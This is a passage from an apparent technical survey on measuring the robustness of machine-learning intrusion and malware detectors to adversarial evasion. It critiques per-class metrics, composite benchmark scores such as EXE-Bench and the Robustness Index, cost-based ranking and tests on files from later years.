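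However, the severity of an attack that changes only a few features rose from 35.4% to 44.1% against a nearest-neighbour classifier. If severity is the share of remaining flows that evade detection, it may have risen only because the denominator shrank, as can happen when broken programs are excluded from the count. The rate can then rise even though fewer flows evade detection.

*NetGuise* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by counting invalid flows as failed evasions, which keeps them in the denominator. Its rules are also closer to what a sender can do. The attack may add only padding and delays, within set limits, and must keep the number, order and direction of the packets. The published filter of Grini and colleagues checks protocols, services, status flags and yes/no values, but not arithmetic relations between numerical features, so some flows that pass it may still be impossible.

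Evasion remains possible under realistic constraints. *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (2020) reports that an attack that stayed within its constraints succeeded on most of the inputs tested. In *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS*, Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025) object that the paper does not clearly explain how it enforced those constraints and validated the results. They make similar criticisms of most of the white-box studies they review.

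PANTS, a system by Jin and Apostolaki, generates packet sequences that fool traffic classifiers. A standard attack first finds traffic statistics that would fool the model. A constraint solver, software that looks for values satisfying a list of logical rules, then searches for a packet sequence with similar statistics that the attacker could send and that still serves its original purpose. The median success rate across their tests was 35.3%. In one application, an attacker at one end of the connection succeeded 81% of the time against a simple neural network and 99.8% of the time against a transformer. These were general traffic classifiers, some of them built for tasks such as recognising online games, so the rates don't carry over to intrusion detectors, but they do show that attacks can succeed even when limited to packets the attacker could send.

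### Robustness by type of attack

In *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026) examined whether some types of intrusion become harder to detect than others when an attacker modifies the flows. They used ACI-IoT-2023, a dataset of 1.23 million flows from networks of connected devices. It contains benign traffic and eleven types of attack in four categories: reconnaissance (scans that look for weak points), denial of service, brute force (guessing passwords) and spoofing (posing as another device). They trained the detectors on 80% of the flows and tested them on the other 246,283.

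Each of their three models assigns a flow to one of the twelve classes. The first two are a random forest and an LSTM, a neural network designed for sequences. They call the third a CNN, or convolutional network, although it consists of six fully connected layers. The attacks were FGSM, which changes all the features in one step, and PGD, which takes 40 smaller steps. An attack's budget is the most it may shift any feature, measured in standard deviations. Both attacks had full access to the neural networks. A random forest has no gradients to follow, so they tested it on flows modified to fool the CNN.

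| Attack and budget | CNN accuracy | LSTM accuracy | Random forest accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99.1% | 99.4% | 99.98% |
| FGSM, 0.01 | 95.5% | 85.0% | 26.8% |
| FGSM, 0.05 | 56.1% | 58.3% | 26.6% |
| FGSM, 0.1 | 49.5% | 51.3% | 26.6% |
| PGD, 0.01 | 85.4% | 68.6% | 26.9% |
| PGD, 0.05 | 45.3% | 49.0% | 26.6% |
| PGD, 0.1 | 28.7% | 29.6% | 28.0% |

The forest was the most accurate model before the attack and the least accurate after it. Benign flows make up 26.9% of the test set, so a detector that labelled every flow benign would have 26.9% accuracy and a weighted F1 score of about 11%. The forest's scores under attack are close to these, which suggests that it labelled most flows benign. Raj and colleagues recommend the CNN, but its advantage is clear only at the smallest budget.

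The classes differed widely before any attack:

| Class | Test flows | CNN F1 | LSTM F1 | Random forest F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benign | 66,299 | 98.5% | 98.9% | 100% |
| Port scan (reconnaissance) | 88,270 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Ping sweep (reconnaissance) | 9,196 | 96.5% | 96.8% | 100% |
| Operating-system scan (reconnaissance) | 4,753 | 98.1% | 99.0% | 100% |
| Vulnerability scan (reconnaissance) | 4,616 | 98.5% | 99.4% | 99.9% |
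| ICMP flood (denial of service) | 30,996 | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |
| SYN flood (denial of service) | 13,583 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| DNS flood (denial of service) | 10,616 | 99.5% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Slowloris (denial of service) | 10,393 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100% |
| UDP flood (denial of service) | 142 | 34.3% | 51.8% | 96.7% |
| Dictionary attack (brute force) | 7,418 | 99.3% | 99.5% | 100% |
| ARP spoofing (spoofing) | 1 | 4.1% | 9.5% | 0% |

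Under attack, F1 fell by up to 78 percentage points for reconnaissance but by only 0.04 points for brute force. Raj and colleagues show the scores of individual classes after the attack only in charts, but they describe the main patterns. With FGSM at a budget of 0.1, the CNN still partly recognised DNS and ICMP floods, while the forest's scores were near zero for most classes. With PGD at the same budget, the CNN did better than the LSTM on operating-system and vulnerability scans but worse on benign traffic. ARP spoofing and UDP floods became undetectable in many settings.

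The 78% is not an evasion rate, because F1 also falls when the model mistakes one attack for another. If it labels a port scan as a ping sweep, F1 falls for both classes, but an analyst would still get an alarm. The researchers also modified the benign flows, which a real attacker has no reason to do. *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation* (2025) leaves benign traffic unchanged for that reason and reports mainly the detection rate. The attacks also ignored the dependencies between features, and Raj and colleagues themselves say that FGSM and PGD "will still result in broken network packet samples".

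They also give each class a robustness score, which is below 1.5 for several types of scan and above 8 for brute force. The score is named after CLEVER, an established estimate of evasion distance, but their formula only averages the distances between flows of the same class. Because the calculation doesn't involve a detector, the score measures how varied the flows are and can't show how easily they evade detection.

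### Why another random forest held up

Zaro's random forest, by contrast, still detected 99.7% of attack flows when the attacker could roughly double a typical feature. An exact search proved that, for at least 99.8% of the flows examined, no combination of allowed changes would evade the forest, so the high detection rate wasn't due to a weak attack.

Several differences between the two studies could explain the gap, including their data, budgets and scoring, but the choice of features is a likely one. Zaro removed flow identifiers and timestamps before training, while Raj and colleagues kept both and let the attack change them. They encoded each flow's identifier as a number, and shifting that number slightly has no meaning on a network. If different attacks ran at different times during the recording, the forest could have scored nearly 100% by learning when each attack ran, and a small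 shift in the timestamps might then have been enough to make it misclassify flows. Retraining the forest without these two features would test this explanation.

*A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (Atif and Ali, 2026) reports what looks like a similar shortcut in another dataset. The benign and malicious traffic came from different machines, and a counter in each packet helped to reveal which machine had sent it. A model trained without that counter still had an F1 score of only 5% on a second network. Removing seven other suspect features as well raised this to 81%. The score on the original network stayed at 99.7%, so testing on that network alone would not have revealed the problem.

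### Averages and rare classes

Raj and colleagues weight each class by its number of flows. Port scans make up 36% of the test set and UDP floods 0.06%. If a detector went from catching every UDP flood to missing them all, its overall accuracy would fall by 0.06 percentage points. This average mostly reflects how the detector handles port scans, benign traffic and ICMP floods.

Giving all twelve classes equal weight lowers the CNN's average F1 before the attack from 99.2% to 85.7%. But then a twelfth of the result depends on one flow, the only ARP spoofing flow in the test set. The CNN's score of 4.1% on that class looks like a near-total failure. In terms of the counts for one class,

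F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

This score is zero unless the model finds at least one flow, so the CNN must have found the only ARP spoofing flow. Its score is low because it also gave that label to about 47 other flows: 2/(2 + 47) = 4.1%. The forest scored 0% because it missed the flow. The detection rates for ARP spoofing are therefore 100% for the CNN and 0% for the forest, but both are meaningless because they are based on a single flow. For UDP floods, the CNN's 34.3% could even mean that it found all 142 and wrongly applied the label to about 544 other flows.

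A few dozen flows are too few to measure a detector's miss rate precisely. Zaro's test set has 32 flows of web attacks. If a detector missed 16 of them, the 95% interval for its true miss rate would run from about 34% to 66%. Measuring a rate near 50% to within five points takes about 400 independent flows, and more if some come from the same attack session, because those are often near-copies. Zaro also tested detectors on types of attack missing from their training data. The results for web attacks and for botnets, which had 221 flows, varied so much between runs that Zaro drew no conclusion about either.

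Zaro's convolutional network detected 90.9% of modified flows when all flows counted equally, and 84.7% when each of the six attack types counted equally. The second figure is lower because the network was weakest on web attacks and botnets, which make up only 253 test flows but a third of the weight in that average.

### Reading errors by class before and after an attack

A useful table starts with counts. In this invented example, an attacker modifies 10,000 malicious flows of four types:

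| Class | Test flows | Flagged before | Flagged after | Evasion rate | Miss rate under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Port scan | 8,000 | 7,920 | 7,524 | 5% | 6% |
| Flood | 1,500 | 1,485 | 1,470 | 1% | 2% |
| Password guessing | 460 | 450 | 90 | 80% | 80% |
| Spoofing | 40 | 30 | 15 | 50% | 63% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,885 | 9,099 | 8% | 9% |

Four in five password-guessing flows that the detector caught before the attack now get through, although the bottom row looks reassuring. The 95% interval for that rate, based on 450 flows, is about 76% to 83%, so chance can't explain it. The interval for spoofing is about 33% to 67%, so we can conclude only that the attack sometimes works on spoofing flows. The detector missed a quarter of these flows even before the attack.

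"Flagged" here means the detector gave the flow any malicious label. A detector that names the attack type needs a second table, with the true class in the rows and the assigned class in the columns, to separate flows it passed as benign from flows it assigned to the wrong attack type.

A results table also needs a row for benign traffic, showing the number of false alarms at the same threshold. In Atif and Ali's tests, a language model adapted to read flow statistics beat a set of decision trees by about 17 points of F1 at a medium attack strength. Both had false-positive rates below 1%, so the language model's lead came from better detection. On a new network, the same language model wrongly flagged 78% of benign flows, yet its F1 score was still moderate. Half the flows in that test were malicious, and a detector that flags every flow would get an F1 score of 67% on that mixture.

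In *Enhancing Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Soltani, Nejadshamsi and colleagues (2026) altered only features they considered changeable. Their table shows a decision tree's F1 score rising from 57.7% to 63.2% on one dataset under their main attack, although the text describes a fall. The modifications may have made malicious flows easier to recognise, or the attacked test set may have had a different mix of flows. Average scores can't distinguish between these explanations, but the underlying counts could help.

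### When to report the worst class

The average is the right figure for estimating how many malicious flows will get through, provided the test set has roughly the same mix of attacks as the network. It is a poor guide when attackers can choose their method, because they will prefer whichever one the detector handles worst. Someone who can get in by guessing passwords, for example, doesn't need to hide a port scan. When attackers have this choice, evaluations should report the result for the worst class alongside the average, especially if a single successful intrusion of that type would do serious harm.

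Even an average detection rate close to 100% can hide a class of attack that the detector mostly misses. Bunzel and Siwakoti built a detector that looks for signs of the timing attack, and it caught 99.7% of 39,058 modified stretches of traffic. But for port scans and service scans aimed at one smart light bulb, it caught only 28% and 24%. It missed 111 stretches in total, so these two groups can contain at most about 150, too few to affect the overall rate much. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) introduces a combined score, the Robustness Index, in a study of fifteen models. A combined score like this can hide such a group just as easily.

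The evasion rate of the worst class can mislead too, because when there are many small classes, the highest rate is likely to be partly due to chance. If ten classes have 30 flows each and a true evasion rate of 20%, the worst will typically show a rate of about 30%. A reasonable rule is to choose the worst class only from those with a few hundred detected flows, report its interval, and list smaller classes as plain counts, such as "15 of 30 evaded". If a small class matters to the people running the network, they need to collect more examples of it before relying on its rate.

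## Benchmarks that combine the measures into one score

Tests like these produce several figures for each detector, and the best detector often differs from one figure to another. Some benchmarks combine the figures into one score to get a single ranking. The choice of formula can then affect the ranking as much as differences between the detectors do.

### EXE-Bench

Ponte and colleagues built EXE-Bench because earlier studies of Windows detectors used different data, thresholds and attacks, so nobody could tell from them which detector to install. They trained 30 detectors on the same files, drawn from about 750,000 programs in EMBER's 2017 collection, and gave each detector four scores between 0 and 1:

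- P, performance at deployment, is the F1 score on test files from the same period as the training files.
- T, performance over time, is the average F1 score on files dated from January 2019 to April 2022.
- R, robustness, is the area under the security evaluation curve divided by the largest attack budget, which makes it an average detection rate over all budgets up to that one.
- I, speed, is e^(−t), where t is the average number of seconds that the detector takes to classify a file on an ordinary processor.

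The final score is the plain average, S = (P + T + R + I)/4.

T weights each four-month period by its number of files, so the last period, early 2022, carries 43% of the weight. R is measured with black-box attacks on 5,000 malicious programs, with up to 500 queries per file. The attacks could overwrite part of the header or insert content, including pieces of harmless programs.

| Detector | P | T | R | I | Score | Place |
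| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision trees on EMBER features | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 1 |
| BBDnn | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 2 |
| BBDnn voting on chunks of fixed size | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 3 |
| BBDnn voting on a fixed number of chunks | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 4 |
| MalConv | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.67 | 7–10 |
| NGramConv | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 11 |
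| BBDnn with RS-Del | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.56 | 22 |

The decision trees scored best on P, T and R, but they take about 0.14 seconds per file. BBDnn, a neural network that reads only the first 100 kilobytes of each file, takes about 0.02 seconds. Speed would have to make up roughly 30% of the score, instead of 25%, for BBDnn to come first. Ponte and colleagues point out that BBDnn's robustness may partly come from its short input, because much of the content an attack injects can land beyond the part it reads.

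### How the weights decide the order

Lower in the ranking, the order depends heavily on the weights. MalConv finished well above the version of BBDnn that uses RS-Del, which deletes random bytes and takes a vote. Yet the RS-Del version had a robustness of 0.61 against MalConv's 0.18, did better on newer files and had almost the same F1 score at deployment. It ranked lower because it is slow, taking about three seconds to classify 100 altered copies of each file. When Ponte and colleagues left speed out of the average, it rose from 22nd place to 4th. It would also beat MalConv if speed were included with a weight below about 15%.

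The unit of time matters as much as the weight. If t were in minutes instead of seconds, a three-second detector would have a speed score of 0.95 instead of 0.05, and the RS-Del version would again be 4th. Ponte and colleagues also tried 1/(1 + t) in place of e^(−t) and found no meaningful change, but they kept t in seconds. A three-second delay is a nuisance on a laptop that checks each program before opening it, but it hardly matters on a mail server that already holds attachments for a minute.

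Equal weights also don't give the components equal influence. P lies between 0.91 and 0.99 for 26 of the 30 detectors, whereas I ranges from 0.01 to 0.99. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a detector with an F1 score of 0.99 misses about 1% of the malware in this test set, and one with a score of 0.91 misses about 16%. That difference lowers the final score by 0.02, the same amount as slowing a fast detector by less than a tenth of a second.

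Ponte and colleagues defend the average by showing that the four rankings agree more than chance would explain. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, is 0.48, so detectors that do well on one component tend to do well on the others. But this doesn't justify the average for pairs like MalConv and the RS-Del version, whose order differs between components and so depends on the weights.

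A better argument for a plain average is that the usual alternative, ranking by P alone, is worse. It would put MalConv second of the 30 detectors, and a buyer would not learn how badly it handles newer or modified files. Ponte and colleagues have also published a dashboard where readers can set their own weights. A plain average is reasonable for a first look at many detectors when nobody has decided where they will run, as long as readers check which detectors keep their rank when the weights change.

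### An easier test for certifiable detectors

Of the 30 detectors, 24 are certifiable, and Ponte and colleagues didn't attack any of these directly because it would have taken too much computing. They tested these 24 only with transfer attacks, using files modified to evade the other six. Transfer attacks can be much weaker than direct ones, as McFadden and colleagues found with REPLICANT. The robustness scores of the 24 are therefore probably too high compared with those of the other six, and the real difference in robustness may be smaller than the gap between 0.61 and 0.18.

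Even with an easier test, every certifiable version of BBDnn still had a lower robustness score than BBDnn itself. The result for NGramConv, another raw-byte network, is less certain because a direct attack could easily reverse it. The combined score of its fixed-size-chunk version was less than 0.01 higher than the original's. That version had lower F1 scores on both old and new files, but its robustness score was 0.15, compared with 0.06 for the original.

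The comparison is also unfair to certifiable detectors in that the score gives no credit for their certificates. Measuring the certificates for the RS-Del versions would have taken about 4,000 altered copies of each file. Ponte and colleagues also set the ordinary detectors' thresholds to give a 1% false-positive rate but left the certifiable ones at a majority vote, whatever false-positive rate that produced.

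EXE-Bench contains no adversarially trained detectors. The fastest adversarial training method that Ponte and colleagues found in earlier work took 5.7 days to make three passes over fewer than 300,000 files, and their own training set is twice that size. First place therefore means best among detectors that were not trained on attacks.

### The Robustness Index

Huda Ali Alatawi proposed a single score for intrusion detectors in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*. The argument for it is that separate figures can hide a trade-off, since a defence may lower the evasion rate by making the detector worse at everything else. The Robustness Index is

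RI = (balanced accuracy + macro-F1 − evasion rate + 1)/3

With two classes, balanced accuracy is the average of the share of malicious flows flagged and the share of normal flows passed. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the classes' F1 scores. The evasion rate here is the share of modified flows that the detector passes as normal, including any it would have missed without modification. Adding 1 and dividing by 3 keeps the index between 0 and 1.

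Alatawi tested fifteen network-flow detectors against eight attacks. The attacks altered flow statistics to evade one neural network, and Alatawi then tested the altered flows on the other fourteen detectors. The attacks did not modify actual packets, so the altered flows may not be possible on a real network.

A modified malicious flow that evades detection worsens all three terms. It lowers balanced accuracy by reducing the detection rate for malicious flows. It lowers the F1 score of both classes because it is both a missed attack and a wrong "normal" prediction. It also raises the evasion rate. False alarms affect only the first two terms.

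The test set has 1,036,823 normal flows, 230,879 unmodified attack flows and 205,224 modified ones. Consider a detector that flags everything. Its balanced accuracy is 0.5, its macro-F1 is 0.23 and its evasion rate is zero, so

RI = (0.5 + 0.23 − 0 + 1)/3 = 0.58

A detector that flags nothing has a balanced accuracy of 0.5, a macro-F1 of 0.41 and an evasion rate of 1, so its index is 0.30. A detector that flags everything is also useless, but its index is nearly twice as high.

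Some real detectors do no better than the one that flags everything. The evasion rates and false-positive rates below follow from the published detection rates and the sizes of the test set, so they are approximate:

| Detector | False-positive rate | Modified flows missed | Index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LightGBM (decision trees) | 6% | 25% | 0.85 |
| Multilayer perceptron (a small neural network) | 1% | 32% | 0.83 |
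| The neural network that the attacks targeted | 2% | 82% | 0.59 |
| Flags everything | 100% | 0% | 0.58 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | not calculated | 72% | 0.54 |
| Flags nothing | 0% | 100% | 0.30 |

LightGBM ranked first among the undefended detectors and the perceptron second. On this test set, where almost 30% of flows are malicious, LightGBM catches about 30,000 more malicious flows than the perceptron and raises about 52,000 more false alarms. Some operators might accept that. On a network where one flow in a thousand is malicious, the same rates would produce about 70 more detections and 50,000 more false alarms per million flows. Very few operators would accept that tradeoff, which the index doesn't show.

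The highest index in the study, 0.98, belongs to a set of LightGBM models that Alatawi trained on modified flows from the same eight attacks. This score is hard to compare with the undefended detectors' average of 0.68 because these models sort flows into three classes: normal, attack and adversarial. With three classes, a detector that labels every flow an attack has an index of about 0.47 instead of 0.58. Labeling a modified flow an ordinary attack also counts as an error, even though it still raises an alarm.

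The abstract gives the average evasion rate before hardening as 0.41, while the main text gives 0.56. The higher figure fits both the average index and the published detection rates. Alatawi doesn't offer the index as proof of robustness and advises reading it together with its components, which all of these calculations require.

In *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*, Alevcan, Ali and colleagues (2026) rate a malware detector's resilience from 0 to 100. They give a weight of 0.4 to accuracy under attack relative to accuracy before it, 0.4 to one minus the attack's success rate, and 0.2 to how well a second detector notices the modified files. They count every misclassified file as a success for the attack, so one minus the success rate equals accuracy under attack, and four fifths of the weight depends on that one measurement.

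Alevcan and colleagues report scores of 55.0 under a one-step attack and 49.8 under a ten-step attack. Their formula, applied to their results, gives 46.9 for the one-step attack and 54.7 for the ten-step attack, so the reported scores reverse the ranking of which attack did more damage.

### A cap on false positives, then detection under attack

In 2025, Sotgiu, Pintor and colleagues organised ELSA-RAMD, a competition for Android malware detectors, as part of the European Union research project ELSA. It has three tracks with separate rankings: one for attacks on feature vectors, one for attacks on real apps and one for newer apps. Researchers could enter any track without entering the others.

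In *DeepTrust*, Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà (2025) describe the rules of the first track and the detector they won it with. To qualify, a detector must wrongly flag no more than 1% of 5,000 benign apps. The organisers rank the qualifying detectors by how many of 1,250 malicious apps they still detect after an attacker has changed up to 100 features. Ties go to the detector with the higher detection rate at 50 changes, then at 25, then with no attack.

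| Detector | False-positive rate | No attack | 25 changes | 50 changes | 100 changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepTrust | 0.98% | 78.3% | 43.3% | 33.8% | 19.9% |
| Sec-SVM | 0.44% | 75.4% | 15.0% | 10.6% | 5.4% |
| C-PCT | 0.40% | 59.6% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| Drebin | 0.36% | 77.3% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0% |
| SAdvNet (not entered) | 1.70% | 80.2% | 47.0% | 26.6% | 12.4% |

DeepTrust uses two neural networks in sequence. The first, SAdvNet, went through strong adversarial training. If it is confident that an app is malicious, its verdict stands. Otherwise, a second network, which raises fewer false alarms, and a check for unusual apps determine which network's score is used. On its own, SAdvNet detects more malware than DeepTrust at 25 changes, but its false-positive rate is over the limit.

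This rule is easy to understand, and it suits an operator whose analysts can handle only a limited number of alarms. Extra detection cannot make up for exceeding the cap, so a detector that flags everything is disqualified, even though it scores tolerably on the Robustness Index.

With a cap, a few extra false positives can disqualify a detector. DeepTrust flagged 49 of the 5,000 benign apps, and the limit was 50. The 95% interval for its true false-positive rate runs from about 0.7% to 1.3%, so it could have failed on another sample. Detectors also gain nothing by staying well below the cap. Sec-SVM flagged only 22 benign apps, and a lower threshold would have let it detect more malware while still qualifying. Organisers could avoid these problems by setting every detector's threshold to the same false-positive rate on a separate set of benign apps.

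The ranking also depends on the choice of 100 changes, since SAdvNet beats DeepTrust at 25 but loses to it at 50. A detector can also rank first and still be weak. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues describe DeepTrust's lead over Sec-SVM as 266%, but DeepTrust still missed four in five malicious apps after 100 changes. They think that switching between networks hinders an attack that follows the detector's score. If so, an attack designed for that switching might do better, as one that accounted for PAD-SMA's second model did.

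Each track had a different winner. DeepTrust won the first. C-PCT, a neural network designed to preserve its correct classifications when it is updated, won the second by detecting 35.8% of modified apps. DeepTrust detected 77.7% in the same test but hadn't entered that track. Drebin won the third, which measures F1 scores on newer apps and has no cap on false positives, and C-PCT came last. An average over the tracks would have hidden that Drebin, which did best on newer apps, detected nothing after 100 feature changes.

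### Multiplying instead of adding

While tuning the networks for DeepTrust, Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues used a combined score of their own. With F for the false-positive rate and D₀, D₂₅, D₅₀ and D₁₀₀ for the detection rates at each number of changes, it is

J = max(0, 1 − F/0.05) × (D₀ · D₂₅ · D₅₀ · D₁₀₀)^(1/4)

The first factor shrinks as the false positive rate increases, reaching zero at 5%. The second factor is the geometric mean of the four rates, so it is zero if any of them is zero. From the results in the table, J would be 0.31 for DeepTrust, 0.22 for SAdvNet, 0.15 for Sec-SVM and 0 for Drebin.

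Because the geometric mean multiplies the detection rates, a detector can't make up for a collapse under attack with good results elsewhere. A plain average of the four detection rates puts Drebin (19%) above C-PCT (16%), almost entirely because Drebin does better on unmodified malware. The geometric mean puts C-PCT (3%) above Drebin (0%), although neither detector would be much use against this attack.

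The geometric mean is no more neutral than the arithmetic mean. On EXE-Bench's four components, it would give MalConv 0.55 and the RS-Del version of BBDnn 0.36. That gap is wider than under the arithmetic mean because the RS-Del version's speed score of 0.05 greatly lowers the product. The geometric mean makes sense only if a near-zero score on any one component would make a detector unusable.

### Ranks instead of scores

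*Vote'n'Rank* (2022), a paper on language-model benchmarks, argues that averaging treats all measures as if they were of the same kind. It proposes eight ways to combine rankings, taken from voting theory. Ranks don't depend on units, since the fastest detector ranks first whether time is measured in seconds or minutes. Ponte and colleagues also publish each detector's average rank over the four components, on which MalConv and the RS-Del version of BBDnn tie at 11.00.

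Rank-based rules can also be harder to game. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many of a benchmark's tasks a developer would have to train on to put a chosen language model first. On a suite with 24 tasks and 4,507 models, the median was 13 tasks if the leaderboard averages scores and 22 if it uses the mean win rate, the average share of rivals that a model beats on each task. On another suite, with 57 subjects, the figures were 16 and 44.5. A malware benchmark with four components offers less protection under either rule, but the result is a reason to prefer ranks on a public leaderboard with many separate tests.

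Ranks ignore the size of a difference, however. The decision trees in EXE-Bench rank 14th for speed, although they take only 0.13 seconds longer per file than the fastest detectors. A detector's rank also depends on which other detectors are included. For example, EXE-Bench includes a version of AvastStyleConv, another raw-byte network, that votes on copies of a file with randomly masked bytes. This version is worse than both MalConv and the RS-Del version on P, T and R, but its speed lies between theirs. If Ponte and colleagues had left it out, the RS-Del version would have moved up one place for speed, improving its average rank to 10.75 and putting it ahead of MalConv.

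No rank-based rule avoids every problem of this sort. Arrow's theorem, from voting theory, states that with three or more candidates no rule for combining rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions for every possible set of rankings. One condition is that the order of two candidates should not depend on a third. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) looks for cases in which the rankings are similar enough to escape the theorem. In one such case, the models can be placed along a line so that each measure ranks them lower the further they are, in either direction, from its top-ranked model. Benchmark designers can't assume this will hold, since in a language-model benchmark with 57 subjects it held for every subject in only 1,426 of 3,486 combinations of models and measures (41%).

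### The worst attack

Averages over attacks hide weaknesses, just as averages over classes do. Alatawi's best defence let through 3% of modified flows on average. It stopped seven of the eight attacks completely, but 27% of the flows modified by ZOO got past it. ZOO estimates how to change a flow by querying a model repeatedly, without access to its internals. Since the test used 25,653 modified flows for each attack, chance can't explain the difference. The 27% is therefore the figure to use when attackers can choose their method and a single intrusion would do serious damage.

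The rule can favour a different defence from the one that works best against a particular attacker. Combining several detectors without adversarial training cut the success rate of the CW∞ attack to 9%, while adversarial training of single models left it at 39%. But the combination had a far worse worst case, because it let through 98% of flows modified by PGD, the repeated-step attack, compared with 5% after adversarial training.

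A worst-case ranking also depends on which attacks the researchers included. Adding a stronger attack can only make a detector's result worse, so a detector tested on two attacks shouldn't be ranked against one tested on eight.

### Weighing errors by cost

An organisation that knows what its errors cost doesn't need abstract weights. *Intrusion Detection Using Cost-Sensitive Classification* (2008) gives the basic formula. With π, D and F again for the base rate, the detection rate and the false-positive rate, and c_m and c_f for the costs of a missed attack and a false alarm,

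expected cost per file = c_m · π · (1 − D) + c_f · (1 − π) · F

For malware that attackers have modified, the miss rate under attack takes the place of 1 − D. The false-positive term stays the same.

*AI ATAC 1* (2023), a comparison of commercial products, assumes that a computer sees 50,000 files in its first year, of which 580 (1.16%) are malicious and 49,420 are benign. Applying these numbers to the Android detectors above shows what is lost by imposing the 1% cap. If every attacker changes 25 features, SAdvNet catches about 22 more malicious files a year than DeepTrust and raises about 356 more false alarms. SAdvNet is therefore the better choice if a missed malicious file costs more than about 16 times as much as a false alarm. If a false alarm costs $50 in analyst time, the break-even point is roughly $800 per missed file, and many infections would cost more than that. If every attacker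 changes 100 features, DeepTrust catches more malicious files and raises fewer false alarms, so it is the better choice regardless of these costs.

The costs are hard to estimate. *Beyond the Hype* (2020) includes the labour of checking alarms and cleaning up after attacks, and assumes that damage grows with the time before detection. In its model, a very late alert can cost more than no alert, because the damage is nearly complete and staff still have to respond. The organisation also has to guess how many attackers will modify their files and by how much, so it should calculate the cost for several guesses and check whether the same detector has the lowest cost each time. Ranking detectors by cost is the best rule for a buyer who knows the number of files and the cost of staff time, but it works poorly for a public leaderboard because readers have very different costs.

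### Publishing a profile

Researchers who publish a test don't know which of these decisions their readers face, so it is best to report the measures separately. Li and colleagues separately report the evasion rate, the detection rate on unmodified malware and the computation required for the versions of their Windows detector. *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (2026) reports detection rate, false-positive rate, F1 score and the success of transfer attacks for a detector that combines hand-written rules, decision trees and a neural network that examines the program's behaviour.

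Profiles don't name a winner, but they often narrow the choice, because a reader can discard any detector that another one matches or beats on every measure. Doing this with the published scores in EXE-Bench leaves five of the 30 detectors: the decision trees on EMBER features, BBDnn, its fixed-size-chunk version, MalConv and NGramConv. The RS-Del version of BBDnn, which moves between 4th and 22nd place depending on how much speed counts, drops out because the decision trees beat it on all four components. A buyer would therefore choose it only for its certificate, which the benchmark doesn't score.

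## Tests on files collected over several years

MalConv's F1 score in EXE-Bench fell by almost half on files newer than its training data. Someone who relies on a detector for years needs to know how quickly it gets worse. They also need some sign of which verdicts are wrong, because nobody has time to check them all. Researchers can measure both with collections of dated files.

### Why the test files must be newer

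Many studies split their files into training and test sets at random. This makes a detector look more reliable than it is, because almost every malware family ends up with at least one member in the training set. The detector then only has to recognise relatives of malware it was trained on, whereas in use it must also detect families that didn't exist when its training ended.

In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) measured the difference on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016. They tested Drebin and MaMaDroid, a detector that models the calls between an app's functions. In an extended version of the study, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) used 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018 and compared Drebin with DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses Drebin's features. In both studies, about a tenth of the apps were malicious.

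| Detector | F1, random split | F1, trained on 2014 and tested on later apps | Test years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drebin | 91% | 58% | 2015–2016 |
| MaMaDroid | 83% | 32% | 2015–2016 |
| Drebin | 85% | 47% | 2015–2018 |
| DeepDrebin | 84% | 36% | 2015–2018 |

A random split can also hide which detector is better. In the study by Pendlebury and colleagues, a neural network of DeepDrebin's type did about as well as Drebin on the random split, but over the two later years it averaged 64% and Drebin averaged 58%. Drebin did better over four years in the other study, so the choice between them may depend on how long the detector has to work without retraining. The two studies also used different samples of apps, which could explain the reversal too.

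The benign and malicious test files should also come from the same months. If the malware is older than the benign apps, a detector can separate them by checking for functions that Android introduced in between. Mismatched dates raised Drebin's F1 score to 77% in the first study but lowered it to 30% in the second, so the error doesn't always inflate the score.

The last requirement is a realistic share of malware. A version of MaMaDroid trained on 90% malware had an F1 score of 96% when 90% of the later test apps were malicious, and 30% when 10% were. A detector that flags every app would score 95% on the first test set. Estimates of the true share on Android range from 6% to nearly 19%. Both studies chose about 10%, but Kan and colleagues warn against treating that figure as universal. They also found weaker drift in Windows programs and PDF files, so the size of the drops in the table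 may be specific to Android.

Pendlebury and colleagues summarise a detector's performance over time as the area under the curve of its monthly F1 scores, which nearly equals their average. A detector whose score falls steadily from 90% to 30% has the same area as one whose score stays at 60%, so a measure of trend should be reported with the average.

### How AURORA tests confidence

Once a detector is in use, nobody knows the true labels of most files, and the detector's confidence is usually the only information available for deciding which verdicts to check. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025) presents AURORA, a framework for testing whether low confidence indicates errors and whether it continues to do so as apps change.

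Their main test uses Hypercube, the dataset from *Beyond the TESSERACT* (2025), which has 224,965 Android apps from 2021 to 2024. There are about nine benign apps for each malicious one. Both kinds come from the same market and are dated by when they were published there. An app counts as malicious if at least two antivirus products on VirusTotal flag it, and apps flagged by exactly one are left out.

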